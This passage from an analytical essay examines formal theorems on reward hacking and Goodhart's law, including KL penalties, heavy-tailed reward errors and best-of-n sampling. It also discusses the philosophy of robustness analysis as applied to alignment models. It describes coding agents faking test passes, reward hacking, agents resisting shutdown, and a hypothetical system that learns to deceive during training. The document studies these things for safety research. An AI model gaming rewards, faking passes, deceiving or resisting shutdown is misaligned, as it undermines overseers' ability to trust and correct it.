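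The step from slow agreement to reward hacking is an interpretation. The model contains no proxy reward, because all the agents evaluate the same objectives and disagree only about how likely each state is. Their disagreement is closer to planning with a wrong model of the world than to reward hacking. The abstract of Nayebi's earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), presents the results as limits on how quickly agents can agree and doesn't mention reward hacking.

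Nayebi also proves that the agents can always agree eventually, and calculates how many operations would be enough for two agents who share starting beliefs and imitate ideal reasoners on one task. That number has about 19 trillion digits, but it is an upper bound, so the agents may need fewer operations.

One reader of these results suggested that pretraining could supply most of the information. If human values are complex but a model can deduce nearly all of them from its training text, people only have to point it to the right part of what it has learned. A defender of the bound replied that such a pointer is a compressed index into a huge set of possibilities. Building the index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bound applies whenever people supply the bits. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens hold about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can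 store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

The reader's point limits how much the bound matters in practice, because the bound counts bits but doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain. Pretraining that brought a model's beliefs closer to people's would also reduce ν, which would shrink the part of the bound that grows with the number of states. Whether pretraining does this for rare, dangerous situations is an empirical question.

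Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use "inevitable" in another sense. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, but the evaluation measures only some of them. They prove that if the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent divides its effort suboptimally.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, but the evaluation measures only one, and the agent gives the unmeasured quality half as much weight as the measured one. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. This would count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if the base policy achieved higher total quality. The proof also assumes that effort on one quality never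 improves another. If the same work improved both, the agent could not misallocate effort between them.

Wang and Huang also argue that hacking grows without limit as agents get more tools, because combinations of tools create new qualities faster than designers can measure them. Their proof relies on the loss growing as the measured share of qualities shrinks, which their main result doesn't establish. With many qualities and the same weights as before, the loss falls from about 5% when the evaluation measures half of them to 3.5% when it measures a tenth and 0.5% when it measures a hundredth, because the agent has fewer measured qualities to favor.

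### Which definition fits observed cases

Hackability covers the observed cases of reward hacking, but it also covers many proxies that cause no trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing an imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy need not be hacked. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Training is unlikely to find such policies; an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, probably won't discover how to solve climate change.

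Some later writers credit Skalse and colleagues with a stronger definition than they gave. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, for example, credits them with defining reward hacking as optimization that lowers expected true reward. Their theorem shows only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A reader who combined the theorem with the survey's definition would wrongly conclude that optimizing any imperfect proxy does harm.

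The reference-policy definition fits dramatic failures such as the blocked on-ramps much better. It fits less well when, as is common, the true reward rises during training and then falls. If the true reward goes from 5 to 8 and then drops to 6 while the proxy keeps rising, the agent is worse than it was at its peak but still beats the base policy. The choice of baseline also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares agents with the best policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences.

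Researchers who study coding agents usually look for a broken rule instead of comparing two reward functions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule. The instructions help determine what counts as a violation. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), one prompt tells agents that their only goal is to pass the grading script, while another tells them to solve problems normally and not to hack, so the same trick can follow the first prompt and violate the second.

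Either formal definition can represent such cases if the true reward includes following the instructions. Suppose a base model always fails a hard programming task, and a trained model fakes a pass. If the true reward is 1 for working code and 0 otherwise, both models get 0, so faking the pass doesn't count as hacking under the reference-policy definition. It counts only if the true reward ranks an honest failure above a faked success.

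## When optimizing an imperfect proxy does harm

A proxy can be hackable even if optimizing it does little damage. Other theorems describe how the true reward changes as an agent optimizes the proxy harder. In some, the true reward falls without limit, and in others it keeps rising even though the proxy is wrong.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but a shared resource limit forces trade-offs. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it is as close as possible to its maximum.

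In their example, a recommender system's proxy counts ad revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 2 each and the others at 6 each, for a utility of 16. If the system first uses up the spare resources, it raises revenue and engagement to 3.7 each and utility to 19.5. After that, it can raise the proxy only by reducing diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement end at 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and utility falls to 14.1.

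That loss is limited, but a loss can also grow without limit. Suppose, for example, that there are only two attributes, revenue *A* and well-being *W*, with *A* + *W* at most 0. The person's utility is −e^(−*A*) − e^(−*W*), so each unit gained of either attribute adds less utility than the last, and each unit lost takes away more. The proxy is *A* alone.

| Revenue | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
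| −1 (start) | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The theorem assumes that, for any given level of utility, the possible states above that level form a bounded region, so going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, optimizing the proxy can push the person's utility below any level, however low, if some attribute the proxy omits has a low enough floor. This holds for every increasing, continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute, and for every method of optimizing it.

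The harm depends on both conditions. If well-being can't fall below −0.5, the robot stops with utility at −2.3, higher than at the start. If the person's utility is *A* + *W*, trading one for the other doesn't reduce it. The floor also explains why the losses in Wang and Huang's model were so small, since an agent there can't put less than zero effort into an unmeasured quality. A low floor is more plausible for a system that controls people's food supply than for a recommender they can stop using.

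A proxy that includes every attribute can also do harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off differently from the true utility. If a very bad state is the unique best one under such a proxy, optimizing the proxy leads there. In the example above, optimizing a proxy that gives well-being 1,000 times too much weight lowers revenue to about −3.5 and utility to about −32. This result shows only that some harmful proxy exists, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result covers every incomplete proxy.

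### Holding things fixed and changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. The first is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy matches the person's utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the two-attribute example, however, this would prevent the robot from doing anything, because revenue can rise only if well-being falls. Designers would also have to fix a long list of attributes that they may not know about.

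The second change lets the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example, the person chooses revenue, which adds 2.7 per unit, while well-being adds 0.4. The person stops the robot when the two add the same amount, at *A* = *W* = 0, which is the best possible state. In general, updating the robot's goal this way leads to the best state if the robot also freezes all but the most and least valuable attributes, utility has diminishing returns, and the resource limit is suitably curved.

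The revision method works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, doesn't stop the person from intervening, and takes from unmentioned attributes only to improve the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The most demanding requirement is that the person compare all the attributes to know which ones to mention, even though the model assumes that nobody can list them all for the robot.

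Designers can also limit how hard the agent optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove, in their model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits. But they prove that, for any number of bits, optimizing some proxy improves on present performance if the agent has to stay close enough to a baseline.

### The KL penalty and rare errors

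Developers of language models use such a limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's judgments, then train the language model to get high scores from it, with a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of outputs *P* and the old one *Q*:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

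The training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score *U* as the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*, and shows that the penalty's effect depends on how common extreme errors are. The error has a heavy tail if Pr(*X* > *t*) falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* increases, meaning that e^(*at*) × Pr(*X* > *t*) grows without limit for every positive *a*. Otherwise its tail is light.

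Suppose errors exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*², which is a heavy tail.

1. Under the base model, an error above a million has a probability of one in a trillion.
2. A new policy raises that probability to 0.001 and scales everything else down slightly.
3. The KL divergence is 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999), or about 0.02.
4. The expected proxy rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

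An even rarer event requires a smaller KL divergence. If the policy gives errors above a billion a probability of one in a million, it again gains at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003.

Now suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a light tail. At a KL divergence of 0.02, errors can add at most about 0.2 to the expected proxy. Adding 1,000 would require a divergence of about 993.

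Outputs with huge errors in their scores may be no better than average. If the true value has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model has almost the same average true value, however high its score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization fails to improve the true value, not that it makes the model worse.

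Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light tails and errors that are independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(*U*/β), which equals e^(*V*/β) × e^(*X*/β). When *V* and *X* are independent and follow bell curves, for example, the e^(*X*/β) factor doesn't affect the distribution of *V*, so the true value rises as much as it would if the reward model made no errors.

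The heavy-tail theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds. In one experiment, they gave a small language model, Pythia 1B, an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Even though training adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target, the score passed a billion and the text filled up with "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap can distort a reward that really does have extreme values, such as a trader's profits.

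Penalizing χ² instead of KL can also help. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, Huang and colleagues showed that this gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. The policy in the four steps above has a χ² of about a million, so its penalty would be very large.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

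D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Zhang and colleagues prove that for α above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits how far the score can rise, if the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−*t*^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers some heavy tails but not the 1/*t*² tail. The result doesn't show that the true value rises.

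### When errors depend on quality

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as the shape of the tail. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact unless the true value is between −1 and 1, where it adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The true value and the error both have light tails, and the error averages zero at every true value. But very high scores come from this error far more often than from a high true value, so almost all of the highest-scoring outputs have true values between −1 and 1.

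As we select for higher and higher scores, the average true value approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, instead of growing without limit. (The example comes from Kwa and colleagues, who give the limit as 0. The limit is 1 because, within the noisy range, a better output needs a smaller error to reach a high score.) If the noisy range were −2 to −1, the average would approach −1, and strong selection would do harm.

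Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption altogether. When the goal and the error follow a joint bell curve, selecting for a very high proxy value *m* gives an average goal value of about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that *a* is larger than *b*, which guarantees that the goal rises. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = −1.5, it rises by 1.25 for each unit of the proxy. If we swap the two variances, it *falls* by 0.25 for each unit. Their abstract says that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but this relies on the variance condition.

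They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the worst outcomes. The goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and errors exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*². Among cases where the proxy exceeds 100, the goal averages about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/*t*⁴, that average falls to about 0.00000001. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes the weak form, while this construction produces the strong one.

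### Scores from real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models available in 2024. Scores from Starling 7B on 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, as did scores from a smaller model on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts that Starling would rate exceptionally high. Producing the highest-rated one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a much worse trade-off than in the heavy-tail example. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

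Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normally distributed for both correct and incorrect answers, though a few unusually low scores skewed the distribution for some questions. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt, but its scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense. The index describes how scores cluster near the maximum.

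The independence assumption fits the evidence much less well. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks one. The study used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but for five of the reward models, scores varied more among wrong answers than among correct ones in all three sets of answers analyzed in detail.

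If both kinds of score follow bell curves, this pattern makes the reward model choose a wrong answer almost every time once *n* is large enough. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. On one set of school math problems, a reward model called RAMO gave correct answers an average of −2.8 and wrong ones −4, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.2. The formula then gives a crossover at about 22 answers.

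Yano and colleagues found this pattern in 71% of cases. Even so, more sampling usually helped, as these results for one 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model show:

| Answers per problem | Accuracy on all problems | Accuracy where hacking occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 14.2% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% |

The theorem describes what happens after enough answers are sampled, and for many problems that takes more than 8,192. A rule that estimates the crossover from the scores alone and stops sampling there used 28% fewer answers at the largest budget. It left overall accuracy almost unchanged and raised accuracy in the last column from 4.9% to about 8.5%.

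Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suggest that dependence may also explain why true quality fell in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) when a model optimized its reward model's score too hard. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Where training turns a corner

In a Markov decision process, optimizing a proxy can do harm even without rare errors or neglected attributes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this using the region of visit counts that policies can produce, in which every reward function points in a fixed direction. The paper assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route up the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise at first. When the route reaches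 the edge of the region, it must turn to follow the edge, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards:

1. If the route makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, each unit of distance raises the proxy by cos φ times the proxy's length.
2. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ from the route.
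3. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ is more than 90°, which means that cos φ is less than sin θ.
4. So training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the proxy's length.

For the agent with three options, this caution sacrifices some true reward. Its true rewards were 1, 0.5 and 0 and its proxy rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, which puts the two directions about 25° apart. Starting from equal probabilities, training raises the true reward from 0.5 to 0.76, when the third option's probability reaches zero. Training then shifts probability from the second option to the first, and the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops from 0.78 to 0.07. This is below the threshold of 0.33, so the rule stops training, although continuing would have raised the true reward to 1. Continuing isn't guaranteed to help, because true rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0 are even closer to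 the proxy, and for them it would lower the true reward from 0.89 to 0.8.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and randomly generated maps, with 30,400 data points. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the maps and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects fail. Designers would also have to estimate θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if their limit is too low.

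A small mistake in a reward can have large effects when the agent can collect the mistaken reward constantly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a proxy that slightly rewards an intermediate step. Suppose an agent can earn 100 for reaching its goal once every 100 steps, an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for waiting at a halfway point that has no value in itself, the agent waits there forever and earns no true reward.

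Other errors in a proxy can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which gradually shifts probability toward outputs with higher rewards. This can shift so much probability to mediocre outputs that progress toward the best ones stalls for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre outputs as low as bad ones avoids this delay, so an agent trained on it can reach a high true reward much sooner than one trained on the true reward.

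## How much weight a result from one formalization deserves

In theorems about optimizing a proxy, the result can be disaster, stagnation or steady improvement, depending on the assumptions about errors and limits. Population biologists and economists have a similar problem because they also use models they know are partly false. Philosophers of science have argued for sixty years about how much such models can show.

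### Agreement among idealized models

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists can't build a manageable model that is as general, realistic and precise as they would like. They have to simplify, which can make it unclear whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, the shared result is what Levins called a "robust theorem".

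Levins gave an example of a theorem that fails this test. In the standard equation for a growing population,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Biologists had used the logistic equation, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), to derive the result that faster-growing species have smaller populations on average. Here *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its growth rate and *K* is the number the environment can support. Adding a term −*px*, for animals lost to outside predators, can reverse the result. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, this is 500 when *r* is 0.2 and 800 when *r* is 0.5. Levins concluded that the theorem "cannot be asserted as a biological fact".

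Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out their argument. If we know at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But if we know they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement gives us no reason to believe the shared result. Modelers rarely know that one of their models is true, and every alignment model leaves out something real, such as other agents or the details of training.

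Levins replied that observation still guides the choice of the shared assumption and later tests the predictions. Weisberg goes further, arguing that agreement helps us find a conditional claim that is likely to be true. The example is a model of prey *V* and predators *P*:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators, *a* the rate at which predators catch prey and *b* the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. The average number of prey is V = m/(ab), and the average number of predators is P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. Suppose *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1, and the pesticide changes *r* from 1 to 0.8 and *m* from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of prey rises from 500 to 700, while the average number of predators falls from 100 to 80.

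Ecologists call this the Volterra principle, and it holds under changes to the model. If the environment can support at most 2,000 prey, the prey still increase from 500 to 700 and the predators fall from 75 to 52. The original model also implies that both populations oscillate forever, but that result no longer holds once the prey population has a limit.

Weisberg traces the principle to a structure the models share. Prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey. Other things being equal, a general pesticide will favor the prey in any system with this structure. To apply the principle to sharks and cod, an ecologist must still show that their populations have this structure and that nothing else interferes.

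We are confident that such equations can describe real populations because they have made successful predictions before. Weisberg calls this support low-level confirmation, and alignment theorems have much less of it. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, for example, utility functions predicted which outcomes language models would choose but not how hard the models would work to get them.

### What a new variant rules out

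The philosopher Jonah Schupbach explains the value of agreement differently, arguing that a new way of getting the same result supports a hypothesis if it rules out a rival explanation. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) illustrates this with Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water. When Robert Brown saw pollen move this way in 1827, one possible explanation was that pollen has a sexual drive. Seeing the same motion in inorganic grains ruled this out, which seeing it in a second kind of pollen would not have done. The observation therefore supported Einstein's later explanation that water molecules were hitting the grains.

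Turner and Tadepalli's variant of the power-seeking theorem showed that the result does not come only from assuming a perfectly optimal agent. The result could still come from how the modeler lists the outcomes, because the variant counts them in the same way as the original theorem does.

Harris doubts that Schupbach's account works for most groups of models. Agreement between models is a fact about the models, not about the world like the motion of inorganic grains. The truth of a claim about real systems can explain that agreement only if the models also capture the relevant features of those systems. When two models make incompatible assumptions, we may think either that at most one of them can be right for the right reasons, or that the difference doesn't matter, in which case we already expected them to agree.

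Lehtinen's forthcoming paper *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* attributes to McLoone, Orzack and Sober the more basic objection that a theorem is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and would learn nothing from a new proof. Lehtinen replies that real modelers don't know everything their assumptions imply. If they suspected that a false assumption was producing a result, and then derive the result without it, they can reasonably become more confident that the remaining assumptions produce it. They gain little if they never suspected that assumption.

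Lehtinen claims only that agreement among models should increase confidence in a result, not that it should make confidence high, because the result could still depend on a false assumption that all the models share. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the same distinction and adds that high confidence requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any false assumption. No group of alignment theorems comes close to meeting this standard. Orzack and Sober are therefore right that agreement among models can't establish a claim about real systems, but a variant model can still remove a particular reason for doubting the claim.

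### Which assumptions matter

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes assumptions by their role in a model. The examples in this table come from the alignment theorems.

| Kind of assumption | Purpose | Example | What it means if changing it changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Describes the mechanism the modeler wants to study | The robot is unsure what the person wants | The result depends on the mechanism, as intended |
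| Galilean | Leaves out a real influence | Asking the person costs nothing | The influence matters |
| Tractability | Makes the mathematics manageable | The robot's beliefs follow a bell curve | The result may be an artifact |

Kuorikoski and colleagues worry about a result that fails when an assumption changes only if that assumption was made for tractability. The off-switch game holds up well by this standard, because Wängberg and colleagues could analyze it without assuming normal distributions. The power-seeking count holds up less well. Its result reverses when the model has three off states instead of one, so if the modeler used a single off state only for convenience, the result may be an artifact of that choice. Completeness is a different case, because Thornley drops it to design an agent that won't resist shutdown.

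Economists often ignore complaints about an unrealistic assumption until someone builds a model showing that it affects the conclusion. Kuorikoski and colleagues find this reasonable, since a false assumption can be harmless. But this habit also makes it easy to keep using a bad model. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) is named for models whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it anyway.

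According to a passage quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014), a chameleon model begins as a "bookshelf model", with terms that seem to refer to real things and assumptions that aren't absurd enough to dismiss at once. People then use its conclusions in policy debates. When a critic questions the assumptions, the people using the model may answer that it was only a theoretical exercise, or that the assumptions are standard in the literature. People thus examine the assumptions only when they dislike the conclusions.

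Readers can easily take an alignment theorem to prove more than it does, because "power", "corrigible" and "reward hacking" all have everyday meanings that are broader than their formal definitions. This may not be the researchers' fault. Turner and colleagues, for example, stated the limits of their theorem, but a reader who sees only their paper's title will miss those limits.

Readers can also be inconsistent about which assumptions they question. Someone who rejects the 2021 power-seeking theorem because real systems don't maximize expected utility can't then rely on the original off-switch theorem, which makes the same assumption.

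### Refuting a claim and establishing a tendency

One model can refute a claim about all possible agents by providing a counterexample. One such claim is that no agent can be both useful and shutdownable. Benavoli and colleagues describe an agent that does its task but cares infinitely more about obeying. If such an agent is possible in principle, even if unrealistic, and is useful in the relevant sense, the claim is false.

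Whether a neutral agent is a counterexample can depend on the definition of "useful", since the agent can count as fully useful by Thornley and colleagues' measure but not by Thorstad's standard. It also would not refute the narrower claim that nobody can train a useful and shutdownable agent with current methods, because refuting that would require someone to train one.

No single model can show what usually happens in the real world, because "usually" depends on a set of cases and a way of weighting them, and the modeler chooses both. Turner and colleagues count the goals in an orbit, and Karwowski and colleagues count tasks they generated, so neither count measures how often something happens in real systems.

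Many alignment theorems, such as Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards and Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors, prove only that a bad case exists. A designer who wants a guarantee for every policy has to account for such a case, but predicting what training will produce also requires evidence about how often training leads to it.

### How far a proof should raise confidence

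Suppose a theorem proves that any system meeting its assumptions will resist shutdown, and a reader thinks a particular system has a 20% chance of meeting them. Before seeing the proof, the reader thought resistance was 50% likely if the assumptions held and 40% likely if they didn't, or 42% overall. The proof raises the first figure to 100% and leaves the second unchanged. In general, the probability after the proof is

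*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*

where *f* is the probability that the assumptions hold and *q* is the probability of the claim if they don't. Here this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, an increase of ten percentage points. If the assumptions were 90% likely to hold, the same proof would raise the probability from 49% to 94%.

A formal result applies only if all its assumptions hold. Five independent assumptions that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all being true. If one of the five is only 20% likely, that chance drops to 8%. Replacing that assumption with one that is 80% likely raises the chance back to 33%. This is why replacing the optimality assumption with a more plausible one was valuable, whether or not agreement between models counts as evidence.

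### Four variants or one

If we treat agreement between models as evidence, it is weaker when the models could all be wrong for the same reason. The strength of the evidence is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose that four variants each have an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true of real systems, and 40% if it is false. Support from one variant then doubles the odds that the claim is true. Kuorikoski and colleagues call methods independent if, given whether the claim is true, the success of one does not change the probability that the others succeed. If all four variants support the claim and are independent in this sense, they multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. They multiply the odds by only 2 if a shared assumption decides all four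 results, because the last three then add no evidence to the first.

We often don't know which of these is the case:

| Chance that a shared assumption decides all four results | Multiplier of the odds | Probability of the claim, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 80% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 64% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 42% |
| 100% | 2 | 33% |

Even a 10% chance that a shared assumption determines the result in all four variants cuts the multiplier by more than half. At 50%, the four variants together deserve little more weight than one.

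Harris makes a similar point with witnesses to a murder. In one room, exactly one person saw the crime, but the detective doesn't know who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the detective should become more confident, because one of them is the real witness. In another room, either everybody saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. After hearing one of them, the detective learns nothing from the rest.

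The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar provide less evidence together than three independent results would. All three swap values between outcomes on a list, so if the list misrepresents what agents care about, they can all mislead us in the same way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model adds more evidence because it doesn't count goals, though it still assumes an agent that finds the best strategy.

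The 80% and 40% figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often alignment models give the right answer about real systems. Researchers may also mainly try variants they expect to succeed, and a variant that would have supported the claim whether or not it was true shouldn't change the odds.

### The dispute over whether theorems help

Alignment researchers disagree about whether such proofs are worth pursuing. In a forum discussion, one defender argued that a convincing case for the safety of a powerful AI has to hold as the system becomes more capable, in situations far from its training, and for any systems it builds. The defender thought theorems could offer this kind of confidence and would be most valuable if people had only one or a few chances to get things right.

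A critic imagined a team with a computer-checked proof that its training process will produce a corrigible agent, and described two ways the agent could be dangerous even though the proof contains no error. In the first, the proof treats training as smooth, but real training moves in small jumps, and one jump sends the system in the wrong direction. In the second, the contractors who run the training forget some maze exercises planned for rounds 500 to 550 and add them after round 730, when the system has already learned to deceive.

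The defender replied that these were examples of badly chosen assumptions, and that researchers should start with assumptions weak enough to be true of our world, test the resulting theorems, and only then build on them. They also pointed out that results about idealized algorithms carry over to real computers with minor adjustments. Altair made the same argument for agent foundations, and it has the same weakness in both cases, since computation may be an unusually favorable case.

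Another participant thought that even theorems with false assumptions could help. For example, a proof that a program is corrigible in a world that follows Newton's physics could, depending on the details, be strong evidence that it is corrigible in ours. The same participant would be comfortable turning on an AI that was safe if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), even without a proof. The defender agreed that a theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" is most useful when we are much more confident of X than we previously were that the system is safe.

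Others preferred to put the effort elsewhere. One argued that people who think they have only one attempt should look for ways to get more, so that they can learn from failures. Another pointed out that people gambled for thousands of years before probability theory and ran central banks long before macroeconomics. Participants on the other side cited cryptography as a field that relies on proofs, though one of them considered proofs about deep learning largely a failure so far.

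Theorems can also be useful when their assumptions don't match a real system, because they can show that several ideas that each seem plausible can't all be true. Thornley's theorems do this for ideas about shutdown and Lederman's for ideas about incomplete preferences, so researchers have to decide which idea to give up. Even Turner's exchange with Ngo was easier to settle because the disputed assumption, optimality, was explicit in the theorem.

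The critic's examples are a good reason not to treat a theorem as a guarantee about a particular trained system. But they don't count against using it to find where people's intuitions conflict, because a contradiction between two ideas doesn't depend on how anyone trains a neural network.

### Checks for a new theorem

A reader who comes across a new alignment theorem can ask:

1. Does it cover some cases, most cases or all of them, and how does it count them?
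2. How do its definitions differ from ordinary usage? In Gunter and colleagues' theorems, an agent can count as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while.
3. Which assumption produces the conclusion? Lehtinen describes climate scientists who run their models without the rise in carbon dioxide and find that about 1°C of observed warming is missing. Similarly, without the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants, the off-switch game gives it no positive reason to wait.
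4. Has anyone replaced the least plausible assumption, and what do the variants still have in common?
5. What does the result imply for realistic numbers? Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds requires a discount rate below 0.1, which few useful agents would have.
6. Would the same assumption seem acceptable if the theorem had the opposite conclusion?
7. Do the same assumptions imply anything that people can test now? Lehtinen argues that when climate models match past temperatures, this supports their projections to the extent that both results depend on the same assumptions. A model of how training shapes goals could gain similar support by correctly predicting how often newly trained agents avoid shutdown.

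If a computer has checked the proof, the reader can be almost certain that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as the researchers wrote them in the proof language. But the check may add little confidence that the result applies to a real system. If an ordinary proof is 95% likely to be correct and its assumptions are 20% likely to fit a real system, checking the proof by computer raises the probability that both are true from 19% to about 20%. The check adds more for a long proof that few people have read.

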